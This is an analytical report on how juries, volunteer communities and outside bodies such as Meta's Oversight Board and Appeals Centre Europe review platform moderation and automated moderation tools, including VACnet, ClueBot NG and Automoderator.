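Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, uses jurors for a narrow form of content moderation: deciding whether a negative review should appear on a restaurant's page. When a restaurant objects to a review, jurors see the review, the order, the delivery time, the messages between the two sides and the restaurant's defence with its evidence. If more than 11 people vote, the majority decides. If there is a tie or the jury is too small, Meituan decides.

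Over 6 million people had registered as Meituan jurors, most of them college students, according to Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge*. Jurors must have a verified account and a purchase in the past three months, and must pass a test of five mock cases. One juror told the outlet that she often felt she was guessing what the majority would think, and that nobody hears from the couriers, who are often at the centre of a dispute. Another user complained that jurors voted on tone, or for whichever side was funnier. These are individual opinions, but Meituan's process has no obvious way to detect votes cast for such reasons.

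Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, has used jurors to review social media posts for longer. It recruited users to judge cases of misinformation and disputes between users, and in 2021 it introduced a Community Council in which qualified volunteers vote on whether posts break the rules, as Wang, Zhou and Chen describe in *Boundaries of Speech in the Community's Eye*. The largest study of the earlier system, Zhao and Hu's *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System* (2025), analysed 11 million public cases from 2012 to 2021. It found that the votes were usually one-sided and that Weibo used them to endorse its own final decisions. The reasons jurors wrote for their votes also showed that their motivation faded over time.

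A jury like this can make a company's decisions look more legitimate without changing many of them. To judge whether it makes a difference, an outsider would need to know how often the company and the jury disagreed and whose view prevailed.

*The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation* examined how jury verdicts on Weibo affected users' later behaviour. Some cases happened to go to more lenient jurors than others, so similar users received harsher or milder votes by chance. The study used this variation to separate the effect of the vote from differences between the users. It reports a large but brief fall in the offensive terms that users posted after a sanction. There was no such effect among women, whom largely male committees had judged. This fits earlier research in which people paid less attention to disapproval from outside their own group.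 The study does not show whether the verdicts were correct, but it gives a practical reason to care who sits on a panel.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, asks users whether it should recommend a video to more people. About 5.96 million users take part, according to Caixin Global's *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* (2025). The system works poorly for ambiguous videos and misinformation. Jurors are often unsure whether a video is credible, and platforms give them little guidance on how to check.

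Some jurors on Weibo and Douyin serve out of civic duty, while others treat the cases as entertainment or small unpaid jobs. Jurors vote blind and do not deliberate. This prevents a confident member from swaying the rest, but it also means that a juror who recognises a dialect joke can't explain it to anyone before the vote. A panel can limit this influence and still let members share what they know if they each record a first verdict alone and then discuss the cases on which they differ.

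### The League of Legends Tribunal

*League of Legends* is an online game in which two teams of five, often strangers, play matches of about half an hour. Players often insult each other or sabotage their own team. The game's developer, Riot Games, opened the Tribunal in May 2011 so that players could judge those whom other players had repeatedly reported.

Engadget's *Over one percent of League of Legends players have been banned* (2011) reports that players had to reach level 30, the highest in the game, to judge cases. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) reports that Riot later lowered the requirement to level 20. One of the two researchers judged over 1,200 cases as part of the study. Judges could vote to punish or pardon a player, or skip the case, up to 20 times a day, and could not discuss cases with each other inside the system. The majority decided, and penalties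 ranged from a warning to a permanent ban.

According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015), a player came before the Tribunal only after a few hundred reports. Each case covered up to five matches. Judges saw the full chat log, every player's results, the match length, and the reports with any comments, but not the players' names. Between 100 and 150 people voted on each case.

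The file shown to the judges left out the chat before and after each match. One player told Kou and Nardi that he had saved his abuse for those moments because he thought nobody would see it. A Riot employee who looked at the wider record found it and upheld his ban. An automated system that assembles evidence for a panel can leave similar gaps that users will find.

Riot's written rules were vague (one was to show grace in defeat), and a Riot designer said that the company used the Tribunal partly to learn what players considered acceptable. The Tribunal gave judges no place to deliberate, so they worked out what was acceptable on the game's public forum. There they argued over real cases and wrote a shared guide with definitions and examples, which Riot placed at the top of the forum.

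Standards still differed by region, and it would be hard to say which region was wrong. Kwak and colleagues found that judges pardoned 17.1% of reports of verbal abuse and offensive language in South Korea, 14.3% in North America and 9.7% in Western Europe. They suggest that Korean judges were more inclined to sympathise with a player who had lashed out at a weak teammate.

#### The conflicting guilty rates

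People still cite very different figures for how often the Tribunal found players guilty. *Tribunal Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary* (Mowen, 2012) relays Riot's first-year figures, including 47 million votes and a guilty rate of 51%. Five months earlier, Riot had reported 94%. PCGamesN's *League of Legends tribunal study reveals 92.7% of summoners are punished* attributes its figure to a Reddit user who wrote a script to count the last 100,000 North American cases.

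| Period | Punished | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2011 | 94% | Players sent to the Tribunal, according to Riot |
| First year, to May 2012 | 51% | Cases, according to Riot |
| Launch to April 2013 | 80.9% in North America, 86.0% in Western Europe, 85.0% in South Korea | Decisions that Kwak and colleagues collected from the Tribunal |
| Last 100,000 cases before the closure in early 2014 | 92.7% | North American cases, counted by a Reddit user |

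Riot's two figures use different units. A player could face several cases, so the share of players whom the Tribunal punished at least once could be higher than the share of cases that ended in punishment. If verdicts were independent and 51% of cases ended in a guilty verdict, a player with four cases would have about a 94% chance of at least one. But most players probably had not faced four cases in seven months, especially since Riot also said that half of those warned once never came back. Mowen suggested that the Tribunal had become fairer or that players had started to behave better. Neither Engadget nor Mowen explains what Riot counted, so the conflict is unresolved. The 51% looks like an outlier, and quoting it as the Tribunal's normal rate could mislead readers.

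A change in how matches were selected is a more likely explanation for the late figure. The fan site Surrender at 20 reported that in February 2013 Riot stopped picking a player's matches at random for Tribunal cases. The system instead looked for the matches that had sent the player to the Tribunal, which had more reports. Judges who see the worst evidence will probably convict more often, even if neither they nor the players have changed. Anyone who compares a panel's results from one year to the next needs to check whether cases were chosen the same way.

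#### Staff checks and closure

At first, Riot's support staff reviewed every case before approving the result. In February 2013, Riot announced that staff had rarely overturned unanimous verdicts in the previous 12 months and would now concentrate on narrow majorities and even splits. This was a sensible use of staff time and resembles the rule that worked best in the Taobao simulation. However, the rarity of reversals is limited evidence that the verdicts were accurate, because Riot gave no overturn rate and did not say whether staff knew the vote before reviewing a case.

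Khaw (2013), in *League of Legends*, quotes Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, as admitting that some harmless players received "undeserved warnings or timebans". His team had not seen a harmless player punished often enough to be banned permanently. He argued that the right question was what error rate was acceptable, but the post as quoted gives no estimate of the actual rate.

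Riot took the Tribunal offline in early 2014, promising to upgrade it and bring it back. A year later Lin listed three faults, according to Kotaku Australia (2015). Judges saw only bad behaviour, which biased them towards punishment. Verdicts came too late for players to connect them with what they had done. Lin also said the system was available only in English, although Kwak and colleagues had collected more than 220,000 decisions from the Korean Tribunal.

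Riot Games never brought the Tribunal back. Its *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) called the system slow and "sometimes wildly inaccurate", especially when judges earned in-game currency for each "successful" penalty. A judge who always voted to punish would have done well under that scheme. Taobao avoids this by giving the same reward for every vote. Riot added that its automated systems could issue a penalty in less than 15 minutes, and that the Tribunal had become one of the foundations of its models for detecting abusive chat.

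In *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, Blackburn and Kwak (2014) had already trained a model on the Tribunal's records to predict its verdicts, and it performed well where the vote was overwhelming. Software could therefore take over the easy cases and leave the close ones to people. Riot instead closed the jury, which ended the supply of new verdicts from players. If players' views of what is abusive change, a model can't learn this from the old verdicts.

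The Tribunal's effect on behaviour is uncertain. Riot said in 2012 that half of players warned once did not return, and later that 91.6% of negative players committed no further offence after one penalty, as MCV's *Incidences of homophobia, sexism and racism in League of Legends* reported. Neither figure has a comparison group. After the Tribunal had been closed for nine months, Riot reported its best player behaviour yet, according to PCGamesN's *League of Legends player behaviour at record bests despite missing Tribunal*, so other measures must have caused at least some of the improvement.

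### Counter-Strike's Overwatch and the AI it trained

Valve's shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* had a jury system called Overwatch for suspected cheats. Valve invited experienced players to watch a replay of several rounds, with the suspect's name hidden, and decide whether cheating was evident beyond reasonable doubt. Valve combined the verdicts of several jurors before banning anyone. The most common suspicion was use of an aimbot, software that aims the weapon for the player.

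From about 2017, some of the cases came from an AI system, VACnet. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reported a 2018 talk in which Valve programmer John McDonald described it. For every shot, the system records how the player's view moved from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. It uses 140 shots from eight rounds to estimate how likely a juror would be to convict. If the likelihood is high enough, the case goes to Overwatch.

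McDonald said that jurors convicted in 15% to 30% of the cases that players reported and in 80% to 95% of those that VACnet referred. The AI was better than players at choosing cases in which jurors would convict, which Valve had trained it to do using verdicts from the same jury. The conviction rates therefore don't show that it was several times better than players at spotting cheats.

The conviction rate can rise because more innocent players are being banned. Suppose jurors mistake a rare but honest style of play, with very quick turns onto a target, for an aimbot. VACnet learns from their verdicts that this style leads to conviction and refers more players who have it, and the jurors convict them too. The conviction rate also leaves out cheaters whom VACnet never refers, and McDonald acknowledged that subtle cheating remained hard to detect.

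An independent test would need cases where Valve knew from another source whether the player had cheated. Valve could record matches in which testers ran cheating software and others in which skilled players competed on supervised machines, mix these into the queue without telling the jurors, and count the jurors' mistakes. Valve may have run such a test, but the conviction rates are not based on one. GDC Vault's *Robocalypse Now*, the official summary of the talk, says that certain cheats fell by a factor of a hundred. This would be better evidence if Valve had explained how it counted the cheats.

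Valve kept sending players' reports to the jury alongside VACnet's referrals, a choice that a platform with an AI moderator could copy. Jurors therefore continued to see cases that VACnet had not picked, and when they recognised a new kind of cheating, VACnet could learn it from them. If VACnet had chosen every case, it would have had little chance to learn what it was missing.

In 2018 Valve had no plans to phase out Overwatch, but in September 2023 it replaced *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* with *Counter-Strike 2*, which launched without the public jury. The new game relied on automated detection that could end a match as soon as it identified a cheat. The 2018 conviction rates therefore come from a system that players no longer use in that form.

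### How Wikipedia approves and stops its bots

On the English Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits pages from its own account. Bots fix links, update tables and undo vandalism. The site's policy requires approval before a bot can start editing, and volunteers run the approval process in public. The programmer posts a request that describes the task, how often the bot will edit and whether a person will supervise it. Any editor can ask questions or object.

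The Bot Approvals Group, a small body of volunteers with technical experience, makes the decision. Other editors appoint its members after a public discussion. A member usually authorises a trial first, limited to a set number of edits (often 50) or days. The programmer then links to the results so that everyone can inspect them. The group may approve the task, ask for changes and another trial, or refuse. It looks for consensus instead of counting votes, and it can refuse a program that works perfectly because the community does not want the job done.

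A bot's approval covers only the task in the request. Its programmer must answer complaints afterwards, and any administrator (an editor with extra powers) can block the bot if it malfunctions.

#### ClueBot NG's threshold

The best-known bot for undoing vandalism, ClueBot NG, has worked on the English Wikipedia since 2010. It learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as constructive, and it scores each new edit. Its operators choose the highest rate of wrongful reverts they will accept, and the software finds the score threshold for reverting that meets this limit on labelled edits set aside from training.

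According to its documentation, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism when its maximum false positive rate is set at 0.25%, and about 40% when it is set at 0.1%. The operators lowered the maximum from 0.25% to 0.1%. Lay members of a panel could discuss a choice put this way without having to understand the bot's score.

They would still need to know that the percentage is the share of *constructive edits* that the bot wrongly reverts, which is much smaller than the share of *its reverts* that are wrong. On an invented day with 10,000 edits, of which 500 are vandalism, the bot at the 0.1% setting would remove 200 acts of vandalism and about 10 good edits, so nearly 5% of its reverts would be mistakes. At 0.25% it would remove 275 acts of vandalism and about 24 good edits, and the share of mistakes would rise to about 8%. These rates also depend on a set of labelled edits, so the real figures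 will differ if vandals change their habits or if the people who labelled the edits were too quick to see vandalism.

When ClueBot NG reverts an edit, it sends the editor a message with a link for reporting a mistake. Volunteers review the reports, and corrected examples can be used in later training. The editor can also restore the edit without asking anyone, and the bot normally will not revert the same person on the same page again that day. Most errors are therefore easy to fix for someone who knows how, but a newcomer may give up without reporting the mistake.

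#### Automoderator

Many smaller language editions have nobody to write and maintain such a bot. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, built Automoderator for them, and in 2024 the Turkish Wikipedia became the first to use it. A machine-learning model estimates how likely editors are to revert each edit, and the software undoes edits that score above a threshold.

Each community decides whether to turn the software on. Its administrators can then use a settings page to choose how cautious the software should be, what message it leaves for users and where people report mistakes. During development, the Foundation also gave volunteers a set of past edits to judge, so they could compare their decisions with the software's at different levels of caution. A community oversight body could use the same exercise before a platform changes a threshold.

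Here the community controls the settings and the Foundation controls the model. The model learned from editors' past reverts, so if editors have been too hard on newcomers or on a particular subject, it may repeat that bias, much as VACnet could repeat its jurors' mistakes. A more cautious setting would reduce the number of such reverts but would not remove the bias from the model's scores.

#### Who holds the controls

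Wikipedia's control is stronger than a jury's mainly because its editors can both see a pattern of errors and act on it. Every bot edit stays in a public log, including the ones nobody complains about. An editor who notices five similar mistakes can search for more, raise them with the programmer and ask an administrator to stop the bot that day. Jurors on Weibo or Meituan who noticed a similar pattern could only keep voting on the cases they received.

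Some of this is possible because Wikipedia is an encyclopedia. It keeps old versions of pages, so an editor can undo most bot edits with one click, and the text and its history are already public. A social media platform could also keep removed posts, but it could not publish all of them, because many contain private information, threats or abuse. Restoring a post after a week also does little good if it was about a current event, such as a protest. An outside panel would need confidential access to the log and an agreement with the platform on when a fault is serious enough to pause the system.

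Control of Wikipedia's bots depends much more on experienced editors than on ordinary readers. Anyone may comment on a bot request, but it takes time to find the page, learn the conventions and judge a trial. Administrators can block a bot or change Automoderator's settings, and they get that role by earning the trust of other regular editors. Most readers never edit and probably do not know that these discussions exist.

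Experienced editors are also the least likely to suffer from the software's mistakes. ClueBot NG takes a user's record into account and generally leaves established editors alone, and Automoderator does not revert administrators. This is reasonable because these users rarely vandalise pages, but it means that wrongful reverts fall mostly on newcomers and people without accounts, who have the least say over the threshold. Similarly, a panel of a platform's most active users would understand the system well but would seldom hear from people who left after the filter removed their first post.

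## The record of Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's appeal bodies

A user who loses an appeal inside Meta can take the case to the Oversight Board, an outside body that accepts appeals from around the world. Since late 2024, users in the European Union have also been able to go to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under EU law. Experts decide the cases at both, so neither is a lay body. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but can decline to follow the Centre's.

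### How the Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes its members as prominent figures, including academics, media veterans and people from civil society. They serve fixed terms. Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's December 2025 account of its first five years.

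A case usually starts with a user who has run out of appeals inside Meta, though Meta can also refer cases itself. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, the Board chooses cases that could affect many users, are critical to public debate, or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Anyone may then send written comments. A five-member panel normally decides the case, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the decision.

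The Board reviews whether Meta acted in line with its own rules, its values and its human rights commitments. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three types of decision. Standard decisions are in-depth reviews with recommendations. Expedited decisions deal with urgent events within 30 days. Summary decisions cover posts on which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board had selected the case. All three types bind Meta on the posts they cover, but recommendations about rules or software are not binding. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days and may decline them.

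A lay panel could copy most of this procedure. Its members don't need legal training to choose cases by published criteria, invite comments, put written questions to the company or explain a decision in plain language. They would need help with the Board's human rights analysis, which applies treaties written for governments to a private company. A panel that judged posts only against the platform's own rules wouldn't need that help, but it would have less basis for criticizing a flawed rule.

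### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. One decision can cover several posts, but the number of posts reviewed is still far smaller than the number of appeals. The Board can correct only a tiny fraction of Meta's mistakes itself, so its effect on most users depends on whether its cases lead to changes in rules and software.

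Users in the United States and Canada sent 33% of the appeals, compared with 7% from Central and South Asia, which includes India, and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. Meta probably doesn't make fewer mistakes in the latter two regions, but users there may be less likely to know that the Board exists or to think an appeal is worth the effort. A community panel that waits for complaints is likely to have the same problem on a smaller scale.

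The annual report gives no overturn rate, and one would be hard to interpret. The Board chooses cases for their importance, not at random, and 31 of the 65 decisions were summary decisions, in which Meta had already reversed its decision after the Board picked the case. Those reversals suggest that a careful second look by Meta's own staff would have been enough to correct many of the mistakes.

### Three ways to count a recommendation as carried out

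Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response can be a refusal, so this figure doesn't show how many Meta carried out. The Board keeps its own count, which requires Meta to supply proof. In August 2025, when the Board had made 317 recommendations, its count was as follows (the categories add up to 315).

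| Status, as judged by the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta left out or reworded the recommendation | 26 |

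The Board had published evidence of full implementation for 19% of its recommendations, and of full or partial implementation for 34%. Its annual report leads with a figure of 74%, which also includes work in progress and things Meta says it already does. Four months later, the Board stated simply in its five-year report that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The August table from the Board's own data team doesn't support that wording.

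Meta uses different labels. An appendix to its report on the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations, and Meta marks 21 of them "complete", meaning that it considers its work finished, whether or not it has met the test the Board set. For example, the Board recommended that researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool for following public posts, get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. As proof, Meta was to supply a list of former users and how long each had waited, with at least 75% admitted within three weeks. Meta launched a new application portal, declined on privacy grounds to share the list, and marked the recommendation complete.

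The Board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta cited its continuing conversations with users and a public log of product changes, and marked this recommendation complete too, though it described both recommendations as implemented only "in part". The gap between the Board's request and Meta's response is visible because the Board had specified in advance what would count as success. A lay panel can set such criteria without technical expertise.

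Neither count is an outside assessment. The Board doesn't just take Meta's word, but it is measuring the success of its own advice. An independent evaluator would also have to check whether the changes reduced errors, since Meta could fully carry out a recommendation and still make as many mistakes.

The Board has tried to measure the effects of its advice in a few cases. Meta used to remove posts that called people it had designated as dangerous "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". No other single word led to more removals. Meta relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, and the Board's data team then looked at posts with the word that had over 50,000 views. It found 19.5% more of them per day in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. The team had no comparison group, and news from the Middle East could have raised the number even without the rule change.

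The nearest thing to an outside check came in another case, when the Board recommended that a third party examine whether Facebook's moderation of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict was biased. Meta commissioned a report from Business for Social Responsibility, an advisory organisation, which found that moderation in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, and that limited language skills had also led Meta to miss antisemitic posts. Meta said it would hire more moderators who knew the relevant dialects, and deployed a classifier for Hebrew. The report assessed Meta's moderation, but not whether the company had followed the Board's advice.

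### From one removed post to a change in the software

In 2021, the Board treated the removal of the picture about breast cancer symptoms as a sign that Meta's software was failing on a whole class of posts, those in which text laid over an image explains why the nudity is allowed. Meta then improved its detection of text inside images and added a new classifier for health content. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent reviewers 1,000 more pieces about breast cancer that the system would otherwise have removed.

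That figure shows that the software behaved differently after the change, but not how many of those posts the reviewers left up or how many similar posts the system kept removing. The Board later took another set of cases about breast cancer content, and it still says Meta needs to enforce this rule more accurately. The fix also took about two years to show up in the data. A panel that obtains a fix like this should ask for the same measurement again whenever the platform replaces the model.

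#### The cartoon in the image bank

In the second case, software repeated a reviewer's mistake. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that its reviewers have judged to break a rule, and its system automatically removes matching posts, regardless of who posted them or what they wrote alongside. A reviewer had added a political cartoon about police violence in Colombia that broke no rule, so the system took down copies of it.

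Ordinary appeals are poorly suited to this fault because each one concerns a single copy. Suppose that 1,000 people share such a cartoon, 100 of them appeal and 95 win. Meta restores 95 posts, but 905 stay down, and the software removes the next copy uploaded. These removals all result from the decision to put the cartoon in the bank, and users cannot appeal that decision.

In its 2022 ruling, the Board pointed out that if users keep winning appeals over the same image, its entry in the bank is probably wrong. It urged Meta to reassess any item with a high rate of successful appeals and to remove it from the bank as soon as someone found that it broke no rule. Meta set up an internal team to manage the banks better and introduced a mechanism to detect spikes in wrongly matched content. The Board doesn't report how many entries Meta has since removed, or how long a wrong entry now stays in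 the bank.

This is the clearest example of a case review leading to a fix that helped people who never appealed. The members needed to learn that a bank existed and that winning an appeal didn't change it, and then to ask why not, but they didn't need to understand in detail how image matching works. A lay panel could ask the same question of any system that acts on copies. It could also request a regular list of the items with the most successful appeals.

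#### The first ruling on a disabled account

In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a decision by Meta to disable an account permanently (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). Meta referred five posts from the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers. Two showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third made an abusive sexual allegation about her. The other two contained an anti-gay slur and a sexual image posted with a call to deport the couple in it.

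Meta can permanently ban an account in two ways. Most violations can add a strike, which expires after a year, and Meta disables an account that collects enough strikes. It can also ban an account for a single violation that is serious enough. This account was approaching the strike limit. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who passed the complaint to internal reviewers, and the reviewers removed only the sexual allegation. When she complained again, they recognised the two threats and immediately disabled the account.

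The Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta had handled the account. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly, and a journalist without friends at the company would have had no way to get help. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the only restriction it uses on Instagram is a block on live broadcasting, which doesn't stop a user from posting threatening pictures. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only for a set period instead.

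Some of the faults were publicly visible. Meta states on one public page that a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, and on another that this happens after ten. Anyone who read both pages could have found the contradiction, so comparing public pages for contradictions is a good early task for a lay panel.

The evidence about automation came mostly from the public. More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms, and many of them had lost accounts. Some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said the company had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these reports anecdotal and did not test them. It argued that an appeal isn't effective if it sends the same facts through the same automated process, and that human reviewers should take uncertain cases first, especially those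 where one mistaken decision ends an account.

The case was a poor test of automated bans because Meta chose it, internal experts made the decision, and the account holder had posted clear threats. The Board's charter doesn't give it the power to hear cases from users who believe software banned them by mistake. A panel that can review only the bans a company selects will hear difficult cases but may miss careless bans entirely.

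Because the ruling was a pilot, the Board offered general principles rather than formal recommendations, which Meta usually has to answer within 60 days. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta as welcoming the decision, noting that the Board had upheld the ban, and promising an update after it had reviewed the Board's suggestions. The image bank case had produced a specific request that outsiders could follow up, but this ruling did not.

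### The election errors of October 2026

On Saturday 17 October 2026, Meta's software disabled the Instagram account of the No Kings movement, which was organising protests against President Trump across the United States. Meta apologised and restored the account. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* reports that the company blamed automated systems that act on accounts with very frequent posts, shares or comments. In another statement, quoted in The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta said the spike in activity had been mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour.

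If that is right, nothing the movement wrote caused the ban. A panel could have read every post on the account and found no violation, but still not known why the account was banned.

Meta's systems had also taken down the campaign advertising account of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, shortly before a runoff election. The company admitted that its systems had wrongly flagged one of his advertisements as a possible fraud involving a government programme, according to JC's *Conselho da Meta aponta falhas recorrentes em moderação eleitoral no Brasil* (2026). It also acknowledged a fault that had stopped it counting views of posts for most of 7 October. Lula's supporters accused the company of interfering in the election. Meta denied favouring either candidate and said the counting fault had affected users worldwide.

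The Board responded quickly to both episodes, issuing a non-binding public statement on 20 October. It described recurring failures but did not find that Meta had acted on purpose. It said that specialists inside Meta should have reviewed the action against Lula's advertising accounts. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* reports that the Board also said automated tools must take language, nuance and political context into account.

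The Board's remedy for No Kings was cross-check, a programme that gives prominent accounts extra review before Meta acts against them. The Board thought this would probably have prevented the mistake. But it had earlier criticised cross-check for favouring powerful users, and had made 32 recommendations to change it. Even with No Kings on the list, a small local group with the same spike in activity would still have lost its account, and Meta might not have noticed or apologised.

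The statement also returned to a recommendation the Board thought Meta had been slow to carry out. After the violence that followed Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a framework to evaluate its work on elections. In June 2025 Meta reported that it had created one, with eight parts, and considered the recommendation implemented. By October 2026 Meta still had no public measures of how well its election work performed or where it fell short, according to the Board's statement in Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026). It published counts of archived advertisements and removed accounts, which measure activity rather than results. Meta's records would therefore have counted the framework as a success for more than a year without public measures of performance.

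### The dispute over the Board's legitimacy

The Board's defenders can point to benefits users never had before. It publishes its reasons, so people can dispute a ruling on its merits and the Board can refer to it in later decisions. It can also ask Meta questions that an outsider could not, and in the account case the company answered all of them.

Some of the Oversight Board's advice has led to changes that affect millions of users. Since 2024 Meta has told users which specific policy it thinks they broke. Users can also explain themselves when they appeal. In February 2024 people sent more than 7 million appeals over posts removed under the rules on hateful conduct, and 80% added context, such as that the post was satire or condemnation. Another change lets people avoid a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million users started the lesson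 in three months of 2025, and more than 80% of them finished it. Each of these changes probably did more for ordinary users than the Board's 65 decisions in 2024 did directly. But the figures only measure how many people used these features, and don't show whether appeals became more accurate or whether people who took the lesson broke fewer rules.

Critics' first objection is that the Board hears too few cases. It chooses which ones to hear, and a user with a good complaint has almost no chance of a ruling. This matters more if Meta presents the Board as a remedy for users than if the Board is there to find faults in the system, since one case about a cartoon was enough to expose the problem with the image banks. The two purposes require selecting cases differently, so a new panel should decide which purpose it serves before it opens for appeals.

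The other objection is that the Board's power depends on Meta. Its decisions bind Meta only because the company agreed to be bound, and no law would stop Meta from ending the arrangement once its commitments run out. Perez (2026), in *Meta’s Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency*, reports that the Board now has funding through 2028. Meta also sets the limits of the Board's authority, which is why the Board waited more than five years for its first case about a disabled account. The Board can ask for data but cannot compel Meta to supply it. In its own five-year report, the Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like", and that no other platform has set up or joined anything similar.

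The Board says Meta has kept both of its promises, to obey the rulings on posts and to answer the recommendations, which counts in the Board's favour. But a company can limit an overseer without breaking a promise, by marking a recommendation complete or referring a case that it expects to win.

The 20 or so members have no mandate from users either. They address this partly by applying international human rights law as a universal standard and partly by inviting comments, receiving 3,250 in 2024. Human rights law gives the decisions some consistency, but hard cases still depend on the judgement of appointed experts. A lay panel would have a better claim to speak for users but a weaker claim to legal consistency. It would depend on the company just as much if its authority came only from the company's agreement.

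### Dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act

European law gives outside review a firmer basis. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act entitles people and organisations in the EU to challenge a platform's moderation decisions before a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body. A platform can't abolish these bodies or decide which disputes they hear. The platform must engage with them in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow their decisions.

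Appeals Centre Europe, one of several such bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and users can submit disputes for free. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), staff first check that the dispute falls within the Centre's scope, which excludes illegal content, copyright, impersonation and hacked accounts. They then ask the platform for the post, or for the last piece of content that led to an account's suspension. A team of experts decides whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions that draw on human rights. Decisions take 65 days on average.

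If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without judging the content. The platform can ignore that decision. If the disputed post is still online, the Centre can instead review it using the link the user supplied.

#### Results from April 2025 to March 2026

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first. By the end of the period, it had made about 10,300 decisions on eligible disputes. The table lists default decisions separately. Some figures are rounded, and the number of defaults on accounts is the remainder after subtracting the other two types, so it includes a few disputes about Pages and Groups.

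| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform removed | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A post the platform left up | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| A suspended account | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Default decisions made up 72% of the total. Adding them to the real reversals would produce an overturn rate of 88%, but most of that would reflect the platforms' failure to send files. The 59% rate better measures how often the experts disagreed with a platform after seeing the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's first report, *Transparency Report* (2025), gave a rate of more than three-quarters for its first 1,500 or so decisions, which is comparable with the 59% only if it also leaves out defaults.

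Account suspensions became the largest type of dispute as soon as the Centre began accepting them in June 2025, and the process works worst for them. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The 35% overturn rate therefore comes from a small group of cases that the platforms, in effect, selected. If they send the content more readily when a ban was justified, the rate understates how often they wrongly suspend accounts.

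Even the 59% isn't an error rate, and it includes disputes submitted by organisations as well as individual users. Three organisations that work against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over posts left up, and the Centre found for them in 68% of these. Without them, the rate for posts left up would fall from 63% to roughly 58%. Other certified bodies have different users and different rules on what they accept, so they could report very different results.

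Rates also varied by policy. When users complained that a platform had left up hate speech, the Centre agreed in 70% of the cases it reviewed, compared with 31% for misinformation. The Centre overturned TikTok's decisions in 83% of hate speech disputes and YouTube's in 58%, but these rates are harder to compare because the organisations may have sent it different kinds of posts from each platform.

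#### What the community organisations added

The Centre also accepts disputes about posts that a platform has left up, so it sees some missed violations that never reach most appeal panels, though someone still has to find them. digiQ, the Slovak organisation, collected posts, nearly all in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants, gay people and religious minorities. According to the Centre, automated filters had missed the posts or the platforms had not assessed them. The Centre found violations in 84% of the digiQ disputes it reviewed.

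This is a workable division of labour. People who know the language and the local insults look for weaknesses in the platform's moderation, and an independent reviewer checks each example against the platform's rule. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because digiQ went looking for bad posts, but they give a platform good reason to test its filters in Slovak. A lay panel could either gather cases in its own community and have a certified body rule on them, or review cases that local groups send in. The Centre decides individual disputes and doesn't include general observations about policy in its decisions, so someone else has to point out the pattern and demand change.

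#### Whether platforms comply

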